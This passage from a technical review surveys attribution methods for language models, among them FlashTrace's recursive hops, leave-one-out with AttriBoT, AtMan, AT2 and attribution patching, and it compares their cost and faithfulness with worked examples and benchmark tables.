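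Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that ALTI ignores the classifier on top of the transformer and therefore can't explain why the model predicts one class rather than another. In a language model, a method of this kind gives the same scores whether it is explaining why the model predicted "barking" instead of "crying" or "barking" instead of "walking". The scores are also never negative. And because the method treats the attention weights as fixed, the tokens that determined where a head attended get no credit, as with LRP methods that treat these weights as constants.

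Pan and colleagues accept this distinction. They say closeness measures how much of a source token's representation reaches the target, rather than causal effect, and they use removal tests to check that the two agree.

### When reasoning tokens absorb the scores

Current language models often write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which complicates attribution. Suppose a prompt contains the statements "X1 is 7" and "X2 equals X1". The model writes "so X2 is 7" and then answers "7". If the model copies the answer from its own sentence, the 7 in the prompt gets a low score, even though changing it would have changed both the reasoning and the answer.

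Gradients can't fully fix this because choosing a reasoning token is a discrete step with no derivative. The software looks up the chosen token's embedding and feeds it back in as new input. A gradient from the answer can still pass through the hidden states at the reasoning positions to the prompt, but it doesn't capture how a different prompt could have changed the words the model wrote.

Pan and colleagues tested for this effect in a pilot study, giving Qwen3-8B a puzzle in which variables refer to one another and having it answer either directly or after writing out its reasoning. As the reasoning grew longer, its share of the total attribution score rose from about 80 percent to over 90. The share of relevant input tokens that ranked in the top 10 percent of input tokens by score fell from 26 percent to below 10. Random scores would place 10 percent of them there on average, so the attribution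 scores had become no better than chance at finding the relevant tokens.

This is weak evidence for the size of the effect. According to the appendix, the pilot used one example and the recovery figures came from a perturbation method, whereas the main text gives AttnLRP as the source of the scores.

High scores for reasoning tokens can correctly show what the answer depended on once the reasoning text was fixed. This is the right information for checking whether the answer follows from the reasoning. But finding which passage of a document led to the answer requires tracing the dependence back through the reasoning.

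### FlashTrace: spans and recursive hops

Pan and colleagues' method, FlashTrace, traces importance by scoring a whole span of generated tokens at once, then repeating the calculation with the reasoning tokens as the new target.

Scoring a span $S$ with IFR takes a separate calculation for each of its $M$ tokens. FlashTrace first adds up the hidden states in the span, $Y_S = \sum_{i\in S} y_i$, and measures closeness to this sum. The contribution of source position $j$ then simplifies. For one head, with $v_j$ for its value vector after projection,

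$$\sum_{i \in S} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j = v_j \sum_{i \in S} \alpha_{ij} .$$

The vector $v_j$ doesn't depend on the target position, so the program can add the attention weights, which are single numbers, and then multiply the vector by their sum once. If three answer tokens give position $j$ weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, its total contribution is $0.8\,v_j$. For $M$ target tokens, $N$ source positions and hidden states of width $D$, the work per layer falls from about $MND$ operations to $N(M + D)$. With 5,000 target tokens and a width of 4,096, this part of the calculation takes about 2,250 times fewer operations.

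Scoring the sum can give a different result from scoring each token separately, because closeness is nonlinear. If a source contributes (1, 0) to one answer token and (−1, 0) to another, its total contribution is zero and so is its score. Pan and colleagues mention this possibility but say they saw no harm from it in practice.

A recursive hop then explains the reasoning. Let $w^{(0)}$ be the scores from the first calculation, scaled to add up to 1. FlashTrace takes the reasoning tokens $T$ as the next target, with each one weighted by its score:

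$$Y^{(1)} = \sum_{j \in T} w_j^{(0)}\, y_j .$$

This gives new scores $w^{(1)}$ for everything before and within the reasoning. If $\rho_k$ is the share of the score that went to the reasoning tokens in hop $k$, the final scores for the input are

$$w_{\text{final}} = w_I^{(0)} + \rho_0\, w_I^{(1)} + \rho_0\rho_1\, w_I^{(2)} + \cdots$$

where the subscript $I$ means that only the scores of input tokens count. For example, suppose the first calculation gives 0.08 to a word in the question, 0.02 to a fact in the document and 0.90 to the reasoning. The next hop gives 0.10 to the question word, 0.30 to the fact and 0.60 to earlier reasoning. After one hop, the question word has 0.08 + 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.17 and the fact has 0.02 + 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.29, so the fact now ranks first. The remaining 0.54 stays with the reasoning, and the method drops it unless there is another hop.

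FlashTrace adds up the scores from all layers, whereas ALTI multiplies the layers' matrices. FlashTrace therefore does not undo the mixing in hidden states, and a position's score includes everything its hidden state supplies in a late layer, even if most of that information came from other tokens.

### What FlashTrace gains in speed and accuracy

FlashTrace took under 20 seconds to trace a span of 5,000 generated tokens on a machine with five 80 GB GPUs. IFR, the fastest alternative in that test, took more than 38 minutes. IG ran out of memory on most samples of the long-context benchmark RULER, so Pan and colleagues couldn't measure its accuracy there.

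The large speed-up applies only to long spans. On questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs, FlashTrace took 3.58 seconds for a 2,048-token context and IFR took 5.10. The comparison also makes gradient methods look slower than they need to be, because Pan and colleagues ran the other methods once per output token and averaged the results. One backward pass from the summed log-probabilities gives the same total for any method that is linear in its target.

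In tests with 1,024-token contexts, the recovery rates among the top 10 percent of input tokens were:

| Task | AttnLRP | IFR | FlashTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up two hidden keys | 21.5% | 47.1% | 48.3% |
| Look up eight hidden keys | 7.6% | 1.2% | 7.5% |
| Follow a chain of 4 variables | 22.9% | 25.3% | 75.5% |
| Follow a chain of 10 variables | 17.3% | 15.5% | 51.4% |
| HotpotQA | 18.9% | 26.8% | 38.4% |

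FlashTrace clearly outperforms the other methods when the model has to follow a chain. When the model has to look up two keys, FlashTrace is barely better than IFR, and with eight keys every method does worse than random scores would on average. Pan and colleagues report that FlashTrace tends to fail when the evidence is spread over many tokens, and that punctuation and formatting can receive too much of the score. They recommend treating its results as a rough indication of where the evidence is.

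Speed and accuracy can also point in opposite directions, as in the HotpotQA tests with longer contexts:

| Context | Method | Seconds | RISE (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 tokens | AttnLRP | 1.19 | 0.383 |
| | IFR | 5.10 | 0.059 |
| | FlashTrace | 3.58 | 0.036 |
| 4,096 tokens | AttnLRP | 2.63 | 0.232 |
| | IFR | 12.71 | 0.040 |
| | FlashTrace | 9.12 | 0.025 |

AttnLRP was about three times as fast as FlashTrace but scored much worse. Part of the gap in scores may come from the test, which measured the probability of the reasoning and the answer together, while AttnLRP and IFR explained only the answer. FlashTrace's recursive hop also explains the reasoning. A fairer comparison would give AttnLRP the log-probability of the reasoning and the answer together as its target, which takes no more backward passes.

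Methods that avoid the backward pass can still use a lot of memory. FlashTrace, for example, reads the attention maps of every layer. On a 4B model with 2,048 tokens, storing these maps brought peak memory to 35.4 GiB. Recomputing each layer's maps when needed reduced the peak to 13.4 GiB but increased the time from 1.98 to 2.81 seconds.

### Does recursion help?

Pan and colleagues varied the number of hops on MorehopQA, a set of questions that need at least three steps. Lower is better for both metrics:

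| Recursive hops | RISE | MAS |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.127 | 0.209 |
| 1 | 0.128 | 0.205 |
| 2 | 0.130 | 0.206 |
| 3 | 0.133 | 0.209 |

One hop made RISE worse by 0.001 and improved MAS by 0.004. With 100 examples, differences this small could easily be noise. The paper's text nevertheless says that direct attribution "performs poorly" and that recursion significantly improves faithfulness. Pan and colleagues write in their ICML 2026 abstract that a single hop "substantially improves" faithfulness, while the abstract of the May 2026 version says only "improves".

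IFR had a RISE of 0.146 on the same dataset, so FlashTrace already had most of its advantage there without recursion. A slower version of IFR that traces every reasoning token separately had a RISE of 0.116. Recursion may therefore lose its benefit when FlashTrace adds the tokens together instead of tracing them separately. The ablation doesn't cover the variable chains, where recursion could help most.

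*Tracing the Evidence* (September 2026) found a much larger effect with a different method, VTRACE, for models that read images as well as text. VTRACE builds a matrix $W$ of direct contributions between all pairs of tokens and adds up every route between them, with a factor $\gamma$ that sets the weight of longer routes:

$$R = \gamma W + \gamma^2 W^2 + \gamma^3 W^3 + \cdots = (I - \gamma W)^{-1} - I .$$

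The sum is finite because a token can influence only later tokens. In one example, the model's answer depended on an officer's cap in a photograph. The patch showing the cap ranked 164th of 176 by direct contribution, 51st by its strongest route and 2nd by all routes together. In an ablation that ranked image and text tokens together, leaving out the indirect routes raised VTRACE's deletion score from 0.187 to 0.273 (lower is better).

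The same paper also tested FlashTrace independently. In tests that removed image and text tokens together, FlashTrace had better deletion scores than AttnLRP on five of six visual reasoning benchmarks, but the gap was much smaller than in Pan and colleagues' HotpotQA tests. On MMStar, for example, FlashTrace scored 0.204 and AttnLRP scored 0.219.

### Graphs of hidden states for real failures

*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (April 2026) uses gradients to trace individual mistakes. It attributes the logit of the first wrong token minus the logit of a better alternative. It backpropagates this difference using AttnLRP's rules, which modify the gradients. Each hidden state's relevance is the dot product of the hidden state and its modified gradient.

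These relevances are the nodes of a graph, and the edges show how relevance passes between layers. To compute the edges from a hidden state $h_t^j$ in a later layer, the method holds its gradient $g_t^j$ constant and runs another backward pass from $h_t^j \cdot g_t^j$ to the earlier layer. The edge to position $i$ is

$$A_{j,i} = h_s^i \cdot \frac{\partial\,(h_t^j \cdot g_t^j)}{\partial h_s^i} .$$

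By the chain rule, a hidden state's relevance equals the sum of the edges to it from all positions in the next layer. The graph therefore splits up scores that the first backward pass already produced.

Each later hidden state needs its own backward pass, but the program can run several passes as one batch. For a 63-token input on Qwen3-0.6B, batches of 16 reduced the time from 0.26 to 0.02 seconds. At 1,508 tokens, batches of eight were fastest, but the speedup was smaller, from 6.23 to 2.67 seconds. The method then discards weak nodes, keeps the largest edges that together account for 85 percent of the relevance between two layers, and removes anything not connected to the final prediction.

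The study collected 926 failures of small Qwen3 models on four benchmarks covering instructions, agent tasks, mathematics and code. A failure qualified for analysis if an alternative token put the model back on a correct path and the logit difference was above 1. Only about a fifth qualified.

The token scores alone appeared to explain most of these failures outside mathematics. In one case, Qwen3-0.6B wrote a comma despite an instruction not to use any. In its scores, the word "commas" did not count against the wrong token, but in those of the larger Qwen3-4B it did. Too little weight on relevant words was the most common pattern on all four benchmarks.

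The graph helped in a case where the model should have written an opening bracket but wrote "First". The token scores were inconclusive because the brackets in the prompt counted strongly against the error. The graph showed that the relevance of the bracket more than doubled at layer 16, from 6.7 to 14.0 in absolute value, and overtook that of "First". Later layers added enough relevance from "First" to outweigh it.

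These are partly judgments of plausibility, because human annotators who knew the right answer decided whether a heat-map or graph explained each failure. A removal test provides better evidence. Masking about two of the highest-scored tokens, on average, was enough to turn the model away from the error. The study also found that relevance became more negative in larger models, and presented this as a sign that they correct mistakes for the right reasons. But some of that change follows from the method. Relevances add up roughly to the logit difference, so when a larger model gives the better token a higher logit, the total tends to become negative whatever the reason.

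The graph left a substantial fraction of the failures in mathematics unexplained. For example, after writing that $(1.0175)^{20}$ is about "1.4", Qwen3-0.6B gave the next digit as 0 instead of 1. The graph treats each hidden state as a single node, and the study suggests that tracing such a calculation would require following individual neurons. The method also can't trace errors that build up over several reasoning steps, because it needs a single token at which the answer first went wrong.

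## Scoring tokens by perturbation or learned attention

Perturbation methods change part of the input or of the model's internal computation and measure how the output changes. They avoid the memory needed for a backward pass, but each change requires another forward pass.

Perturbation often saves less memory than one might expect. In the earlier 8B budget, gradient×input with fused attention and checkpointing stores about 1.5 GiB of activations for a 4,096-token prompt and takes about as much arithmetic as three forward passes. Removing one token at a time avoids storing those activations but takes 4,097 forward passes. Perturbation makes more sense when the software can't run a backward pass, when the user has no access to the weights, or when the user wants to know what would happen if a passage were missing.

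### Leave-one-out in practice

Leave-one-out can score tokens, sentences or whole documents. For a context $C$, a question $Q$ and the model's original response $R$, Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, define the score of a piece of context $s_i$ as

$$\tau_i = \log p(R \mid Q, C) - \log p(R \mid Q, C \setminus s_i).$$

This takes one pass for the full context and one for each piece. The 8B Llama model mentioned earlier took 0.31 seconds per pass on film reviews. At that speed, scoring each token in a 1,000-token text takes about five minutes, while scoring each sentence takes about 16 seconds if the text has 50 sentences.

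Caching reduces the remaining computation without changing the scores. In a left-to-right model, removing the 30th sentence leaves the keys and values for the first 29 unchanged. Reusing the keys and values that precede each removed sentence avoids about half the arithmetic on average. Liu and colleagues measured a 1.6× speedup. Running several shortened prompts in one batch also saves time, but memory use grows with the batch.

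Calculating the scores with a smaller model from the same family saves more computation. The large model generates the response, and the small one calculates how the response's probability changes when pieces of context are removed. On HotpotQA, sentence scores from an 8B Llama model correlated at 0.94 with those from a 70B model, and scores from a 1B model correlated at 0.88. The small model can also make a shortlist for the large one to rescore. Ten sentences chosen by the 8B model included 85 percent of those with unusually high scores under the 70B model.

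AttriBoT combines these methods and can run more than 300 times as fast as exact leave-one-out, while approximating its scores more closely than gradient norms or attention weights do. But a small model can't reveal a dependence that only the large model has, which may be what an auditor is looking for.

*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) estimates the leave-one-out scores from derivatives along random directions. It then removes each of the few tokens whose estimates vary most to compute their exact scores. The method saves time but not memory, because it uses backward passes.

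### Coarse-to-fine search

A coarse-to-fine search scores large pieces of text first, then scores the parts of only the important ones. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei et al., 2025) presents a version called MExGen. It might first score sentences and rescale the scores to run from −1 to 1, then split at most $k$ sentences above a chosen threshold into phrases or words. For a text with 50 sentences of 20 words each, leave-one-out needs about 110 passes if the search splits three sentences into words, compared with 1,001 to score every word.

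The search relies on important words being in passages that also look important as a whole. Liu and colleagues tested a version of this assumption on HotpotQA and found a correlation of 0.97 between the effect of removing a paragraph and the sum of its sentences' separate scores.

Repeated information can break the assumption. If two paragraphs state the same fact, the search may discard both. If both statements are in one paragraph, the paragraph scores high but each sentence scores near zero. A paragraph score far above the sum of its sentence scores is therefore a sign of redundancy.

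MExGen can also use methods that remove several pieces at once. C-LIME fits a linear model to the results of random removals, and typically needs five or ten runs per piece of text. L-SHAP averages each piece's effect over different combinations of its neighbours. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared them by the area under a curve showing how much the output changed as they removed up to 20 percent of the tokens, where higher is better:

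| Method, explaining Llama-3-8B | News summaries (XSUM) | Questions (SQuAD) |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | 22.4 | 56.4 |
| L-SHAP | 22.2 | 57.0 |
| Leave-one-out | 22.1 | 54.9 |
| PartitionSHAP | 20.2 | 38.5 |

Leave-one-out did almost as well as the two methods that need more compute. PartitionSHAP, an existing method that assigns one score to each span of tokens, did worse even though it could use at least as many model runs. All four methods perturb the input, so the usual bias of removal tests doesn't explain the differences between them. The comparison doesn't show how any of them would do against a good gradient method.

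### How AtMan suppresses a token

AtMan, the alternative to backpropagation that Deiseroth and colleagues proposed in 2023, keeps the text unchanged and weakens the model's attention to one token at a time:

1. Run the model normally and record the target's cross-entropy (negative log-probability).
2. Choose a token and multiply every attention score it receives by $1 - f$, before softmax, in every head of every layer. The paper uses $f = 0.9$, so the scores shrink to a tenth.
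3. Run the model again. The rise in cross-entropy is the token's score.
4. Repeat for every other token.

In the paper's example, the prompt is "Ben likes to eat burgers and" and the target is "fries". The initial cross-entropy is 1.72, which corresponds to a probability of about 18 percent. "Burgers" gets the highest score, 14.2.

The method also works with fused attention. An attention score is a dot product of a query and a key, so multiplying one token's key by 0.1 scales down every score the token receives.

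However, shrinking a score towards zero doesn't always reduce attention to a token, because softmax depends on the differences between scores, and scores can be negative. In the earlier self-repair example, the scores were (2, 2, −2), the values were (1, 1, 0) and the output was 0.991. Changing the first score from 2 to 0.2 lowers the output to 0.985. Changing the third from −2 to −0.2 raises that position's weight from 0.009 to 0.052 and lowers the output to 0.948. The irrelevant third position therefore appears almost seven times as important as the first.

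This example has only one head, and the effect might average out over a whole model. Deiseroth and colleagues also tried masking tokens completely, which would avoid the problem, but found the results unsatisfactory.

AtMan can handle redundancy by suppressing similar tokens together. It calculates the cosine similarity $s$ between the chosen token's initial embedding and every other token's. Where $s$ is at least 0.7, it multiplies the other token's attention scores by $1 - 0.9s$, so a similarity of 0.8 gives a factor of 0.28. Joint suppression was designed mainly for images, where an object such as a panda covers several neighbouring patches. In text, it catches repeated words but can miss a fact stated twice in different words. In models that add position information only inside attention, every occurrence of a word has the same initial embedding, so all of them get the same importance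 score.

Deiseroth and colleagues tested AtMan on SQuAD, a set of questions whose answers appear in a given paragraph, using the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J. These were the mean average precision scores, which measure how highly each method ranked the labelled answer tokens:

| Method | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| AtMan | 73.7 |
| Chefer method | 72.7 |
| Gradient×input | 51.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 49.5 |

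This was a good result in 2023 for a method without a backward pass, although its lead over the Chefer method was only one point. The comparison predates AttnLRP and GIM. It also measures agreement with labelled answers rather than faithfulness. Those answers average 3.4 tokens in paragraphs of about 153.

### Value Zeroing and ReAGent

Value Zeroing (Mohebbi et al., 2023) sets a token's value vector to zero within a layer and measures how much the hidden states change. It keeps the attention weights fixed, so softmax can't move the token's weight to another position. In the self-repair example, zeroing either of the two agreeing values lowers the output by 0.495, whereas removing that position from the softmax lowers it by only 0.009.

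Like the forward decompositions described earlier, Value Zeroing doesn't count a token's effect on the attention weights and can't show why the model assigned one word a higher probability than another.

ReAGent, which Zhao and Shan published in 2024, is designed to keep the altered text natural by replacing a random group of tokens with suggestions from a second language model, RoBERTa. If the target token's probability falls, ReAGent raises the scores of the replaced tokens and lowers the others. It repeats this until the highest-scored tokens are enough to keep the target among the model's top predictions. Huang and Chan replaced a quarter of the tokens at a time and ran at most 32 steps.

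The extra computation didn't produce clearly better scores. In Huang and Chan's tests on an 8B Llama and a 7B Mistral model, Value Zeroing's average π-Soft-NS was within 0.01 of gradient×input's on both models, and ReAGent's was almost 0.05 lower. On π-Soft-NC, gradient×input scored much higher than the other two with Llama (0.878, compared with 0.766 for Value Zeroing and 0.761 for ReAGent) and slightly lower than both with Mistral. Although these metrics have the problems described earlier, the results give no reason to use a method that takes 28 or 72 times as long.

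### AT2: learning which attention heads to trust

Attention weights take little extra compute to use because the model already calculates them. But averaging them over all heads gives unreliable importance scores, since heads have different functions. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) introduces AT2, a method that learns how much to rely on each head. AT2 trains a scoring formula once, using the effects of removing parts of prompts, then scores new prompts without removing anything.

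For each head $h$ in layer $\ell$, let $A_{\ell h}(s)$ be the total attention weight on the tokens of source $s$, averaged over the tokens of the answer. The source's score is

$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_{\ell, h} \theta_{\ell h}\, A_{\ell h}(s).$$

The coefficients $\theta_{\ell h}$ are the same for every prompt. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 of them.

Suppose a model has two heads. The first gives source A a weight of 0.6 and source B a weight of 0.1, and the second gives them 0.1 and 0.5. Their average weights are similar, at 0.35 for A and 0.30 for B. If the first head's weights predict the effects of removing a source and the second's mostly don't, training might produce coefficients of 2 for the first head and 0.1 for the second. The scores are then 1.21 for A and 0.25 for B.

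To learn the coefficients, AT2 drops each source from a training prompt with probability one half by masking the model's attention to it, then measures the probability of the original answer. It repeats this with other random selections and, for each one, adds up the scores of the remaining sources. Training adjusts the coefficients to maximize the correlation between these sums and the log-odds of the original answer, $\log(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is the measured probability.

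Removing random groups of sources gives different information from removing one at a time. In the earlier example $2a + ab$, with $a = 1$ and $b = 3$, adding $a$ raises the output by 5 if $b$ is present and by 2 if it isn't, which averages to 3.5. Adding $b$ raises it by 3 or 0, which averages to 1.5. A linear model fitted to all four combinations gives these scores, which happen to match those from integrated gradients. If either of two sources is enough to produce an output of 1, each gets 0.5, whereas leave-one-out gives both zero. AT2 learns from the effects of removing random groups, but its formula uses only attention weights and may not reproduce those effects for every prompt.

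Older methods such as ContextCite also fit a linear model to random removals, but they fit a new one for each prompt, which typically takes at least 32 passes. AT2's standard training uses 2,000 examples with 32 removals each, or 64,000 forward passes. At 0.31 seconds per pass, that takes about five and a half hours. Compared with a method that uses 32 passes per prompt, AT2 saves compute overall after about 2,000 explanations. Each new model needs its own training run, but the examples need no human labels.

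Scoring a new answer then takes less than half the time of a forward pass, including the time to recalculate attention weights from hidden states when the model uses fused attention. AT2 needs only the attention from answer tokens to the prompt, so it doesn't have to store the full maps. In the 8B budget, these weights take about 25 MiB per layer for a 100-token answer to a 4,096-token prompt, compared with 1 GiB for the full map.

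Cohen-Wang and colleagues measured how much the answer's log-probability fell when they removed the five highest-scored sources. They also checked whether the scores predicted the effects of random removals. They tested Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini on summaries and questions, and a 7B reasoning model whose answers they attributed to its own written reasoning. AT2 consistently beat average attention and a gradient baseline. It roughly matched methods that make many removals for each prompt and fit a new model to the results. Training AT2 on a general set of instructions worked about as well as training it on examples from the test task.

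They also used the scores to choose which passages to keep in HotpotQA prompts. Removing low-scored passages and generating the answer again improved the answer, and AT2's scores helped more than those from average attention or a linear model fitted to 32 removals.

The tests measure the effects of removal, which AT2 learns to predict, so they favour it over methods with other goals. The gradient baseline was the L1 norm, one of the weaker reductions, so the results don't show that AT2 beats gradient×input with modified backward rules. AT2's scores also don't have the units of a logit or log-probability. Multiplying every coefficient by ten would leave the correlation unchanged, so only the relative sizes of the scores are meaningful.

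### Finding evidence the model didn't use

*Jevidence* (Cheng, Geuter and colleagues, 2026), which builds on AT2, shows that an attention score can be useful without explaining the model. It studies System One models, language models adapted to choose from a fixed set of answers without writing any text. The method fits a linear formula that predicts leave-one-out scores from attention weights. It uses attention from the last position in the prompt and average attention from several positions just before it.

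Jevidence adds 2 to 7 percent to the time of a normal decision. In tests on 3,279 questions with Gemma-based models, leave-one-out took 33 to 36 times as long as Jevidence, and ContextCite with 128 removals took 68 to 88 times as long. Jevidence found human-marked evidence much more often than AT2 did, mostly because it used the additional positions. On 20 of the 24 models in a wider set, its top-ranked passage matched the human evidence more often than leave-one-out's did.

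But Cheng and colleagues set out to find passages relevant to the question, whether or not those passages influenced the model's answer. Jevidence often finds the evidence for the correct answer even when the model has chosen a wrong one, which helps a reader check the answer but not find out what caused the mistake. Leave-one-out may agree less with human evidence partly because it correctly shows what the model relied on.

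### VISTA doesn't run the model it explains

Ahmed, Selvaraj and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA*, present a method for any language model, motivated partly by the claim that backpropagation nearly doubles GPU memory use. VISTA avoids the cost by never running the language model. It looks up each word in GloVe, an older set of fixed word vectors, and adds the 50-dimensional vectors to represent the prompt. It then subtracts one word at a time and multiplies three numbers:

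- **Change in direction:** $(1 - \cos\theta)/2$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the prompt's vector with and without the word.
- **Change in length:** the difference between the lengths of these two vectors, divided by the length of the original.
- **Dimensional importance:** a sum over the 50 coordinates of the word's vector, with more weight on those whose sign is opposite to the prompt's.

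These scores measure how unusual a word's vector is within the prompt. They don't depend on the language model, its output, or word order, so each word gets the same score in "dog bites man" as in "man bites dog".

The paper reports no test of faithfulness. An optional second stage trains a statistical model to predict each word's rank, but those ranks come from VISTA's own scores, so agreement with them provides no evidence about a language model.

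The scores in the paper's main worked example, "The AI system processes natural language effectively", also can't have come from VISTA's formulas. Each of the example's seven leave-one-out vectors omits one word, so their sum counts every word six times and must equal six times the prompt's vector. The published direction and length scores allow a sum of at most about 0.3 times that vector. VISTA might be useful for highlighting distinctive words, but its scores are not evidence of what a model used.

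### With weights but little memory, or with outputs only

Someone who has the weights but little spare memory should first try gradient×input with frozen weights, fused attention and checkpointing. If the software can't run a backward pass, or the activations still don't fit, leave-one-out on sentences with cached keys and values is the simplest choice for occasional explanations. MExGen's search can then find the important words. AT2 is better for thousands of explanations of the same model, if the user has time to train it and can read the attention weights or hidden states. AtMan also needs access to the attention calculation and still takes one pass per token, so its main advantage over leave-one-out is that it keeps the text intact.

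A user who sees only the model's text output can still use MExGen. It generates a new answer for each altered prompt and scores how similar that answer is to the original, for example with BERTScore, which compares the two texts using another language model. This is only a rough substitute for log-probabilities. The rankings from BERTScore and log-probabilities had an average correlation of 0.58 on news summaries and 0.47 on SQuAD questions. In a survey of 88 machine learning practitioners, 64 percent preferred the explanations based on BERTScore and 31 percent preferred those based on log-probabilities, but this is evidence of how plausible the explanations seem to people, not of how faithful they are to the model.

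Asking the model which passages it used takes less computation but is generally less accurate. When Monteiro Paes and colleagues asked Granite-3.3-8B to rank parts of the articles it had summarized, its ranking scored 9.5 on XSUM, compared with 18.9 for leave-one-out. The ranking from the much larger DeepSeek-V3 matched leave-one-out on longer news articles, with both scoring 13.5, while the best version of MExGen scored 14.1.

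The number of runs matters more with a paid service. With a 4,096-token prompt, 110 altered versions total about 450,000 input tokens, and the model has to write a new answer to each. If the service samples its answers at random, they can vary even for the same prompt. Running the unchanged prompt several times shows how much they vary, and a passage whose removal changes the answer no more than that shouldn't count as important.

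## Scoring attention heads, layers and weights

Gradient methods can also score attention heads, neurons and weights, because the backward pass can compute a derivative for each. Researchers use these scores to find the components behind a particular behaviour, or to choose which weights to remove or retrain.

### Activation patching and its gradient estimate

Activation patching measures a component's effect by running the model on two prompts. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) uses one prompt that names Barcelona and asks for the country, and another that names Beijing instead. A program first runs the model on the Beijing prompt and saves every component's activation (the number or vector it outputs). It then runs the model on the Barcelona prompt with one component's activation replaced by the saved one, and records how much the log-probability of "Spain" changes. A large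 change means the component carried information about the city. Components that do the same thing in both prompts, such as those that handle the format, score close to zero.

Write $x$ for the original prompt, $x'$ for the other one and $n(x)$ for the activation of component $n$ on prompt $x$. The effect of the swap on the target $f$ is

$$I(n) = f\big(x \mid n \leftarrow n(x')\big) - f(x).$$

Patching takes one forward pass per component. An 8B model with 32 layers has 1,024 attention heads and about 459,000 MLP neurons. At the earlier speed of 0.31 seconds per pass, patching every head takes about five minutes and patching every neuron about 40 hours. Patching each neuron separately at each position of a 1,000-token prompt would take four and a half years.

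Attribution patching estimates all of these effects at once by multiplying the change in activation by the gradient:

$$\hat I(n) = \big(n(x') - n(x)\big)\cdot \nabla_n f(x).$$

It takes two forward passes, one for each prompt, and one backward pass, which together take about a second on the same model. Apart from the sign, this is gradient×input with the other prompt's activation as the baseline.

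The estimate assumes that the target changes in proportion to the activation, which is more plausible for a single neuron than for a whole layer. Kramár and colleagues recommend ordinary activation patching for large components. This takes little compute when there are few components. The 8B model has 32 attention blocks and 32 MLP blocks, so patching each one takes only 64 passes in total.

One method for small components is to shortlist them with attribution patching, then patch each shortlisted component individually. The second step removes any component whose estimate was too high. The main risk is false negatives, because a component whose estimate was too low to make the list is never patched.

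### Why attribution patching misses components

Kramár and colleagues found two classes of false negatives. The first comes from saturated attention. Suppose a head attends to two positions with values 1 and 0, so that its output equals its attention weight on the first. In the original prompt, the attention scores are 6 and 0, which gives a weight of 0.998. Patching in the first position's key from the other prompt changes its score to −6 and the weight to 0.002, which lowers the output by 0.995. But the slope of the weight at the original score is 0.0025, so attribution patching predicts a drop of 12 × 0.0025 = 0.03.

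Their repair recalculates the softmax with the patched query or key and uses the gradient only from there on:

$$\hat I(n) = (p_{\text{patched}} - p)\cdot \nabla_p f,$$

where $p$ is the vector of attention weights. In the example this gives the correct drop of 0.995. GIM responds to the same flat region by raising the softmax temperature in the backward pass, which doesn't require a second prompt but is much less exact. Recalculating the weights for every query and key takes less computation than two forward passes.

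The second class comes from cancellation. A component can affect the output both directly and through later layers, and the two effects may have opposite signs. If the direct effect is 1 and the indirect effect is −0.95, the total is 0.05. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 5 percent, the estimated total is 0.0025, a twentieth of the true total.

GradDrop corrects for cancellation by repeating the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and averaging the absolute values of the estimates. Suppose a model has 32 layers and the whole indirect effect runs through one of them. Blocking that layer gives an estimate of 1, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other 30 gives 0.0025. The sum divided by 31 is 0.035. This is closer to 0.05 partly by luck, because it depends mostly on the size of the direct effect,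 but it is large enough to put the component on the shortlist.

AtP\* combines the two fixes. It takes much more compute than plain attribution patching because GradDrop needs one extra backward pass per layer, or about half that many if the program reuses intermediate results.

Kramár and colleagues tested the methods on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They counted the forward passes each method needed to find and confirm the components with the largest true effects. Attribution patching needed fewer than any of the alternatives, such as patching random groups of components, and AtP\* found further components that attribution patching had missed. The repair for queries and keys accounted for most of the improvement among attention components. Averaging over many prompts made GradDrop less useful, since effects that cancel in one prompt often don't in another. The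 study compared only rankings, so it doesn't show how accurate the estimated effect sizes are.

*Matryoshka attribution* later tested AtP\* and found no clear advantage over plain attribution patching. On eight combinations of task and model, the two methods' scores were within 0.03 of each other, although AtP\* used many more passes. The test scored whole heads and MLP blocks, so AtP\*'s repair for queries and keys could have little effect.

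Any shortlist can miss components that matter, so Kramár and colleagues patch random subsets of the components outside it and use the results to calculate an upper limit on the effect of any single one. Neither this check nor AtP\* addresses redundancy. Both treat the effect of patching one component at a time as the correct measure of its importance, but self-repair in attention can make that effect close to zero for each of two components that matter together.

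### Integrated gradients for components

IG also reduces the error from saturation. For a component, it moves the input embeddings in $m$ steps from the other prompt to the original and records the component's gradient at each step:

$$\big(n(x) - n(x')\big)\cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \nabla_n f\Big(x' + \tfrac{i}{m}(x - x')\Big).$$

In the saturated example, if the attention score moves evenly from −6 to 6, five steps give an estimated effect of 0.984, close to the true 0.995. But all components change together along this path, so the result is closer to a share of the total change than to the effect of patching one component alone.

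According to *Matryoshka attribution*, this formula is also not quite correct mathematically. A component's activation doesn't change in a straight line when the input does, so each step's gradient should be multiplied by the activation's change during that step. The corrected formula, called conductance, gave almost the same average result in the paper's tests.

The tests come from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which has 12 combinations of task and model. One task is to complete a sentence such as "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to". The benchmark keeps the highest-scored components, replaces the activations of the rest with those from another prompt, and measures the share of the original logit difference that remains. It repeats this with 0.1 to 100 percent of the components kept, and the score is the area under the resulting curve. Ranking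 components at random scores about 0.25. Scores can exceed 1, because replacing the activations of components that favour the wrong answer can make the logit difference larger than in the full model.

On the benchmark's validation examples, gradient×input averaged 0.46, IG with five steps 0.82, and IG with ten steps 1.30. Thirty steps gave 1.29, so tripling the computation again did not help. AttnLRP reached 1.32 with one backward pass per example, which suggests that the modified backward rules described earlier help with components as well as tokens.

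### Gradient size and ablation in small models

Ye tested a simpler gradient score, the size of the loss gradient with respect to a component's weights. Engineers often use it to decide which parts of a network to remove. The score has no sign and isn't multiplied by any activation, so it measures how sensitive the loss is to a component's weights rather than what the component contributed.

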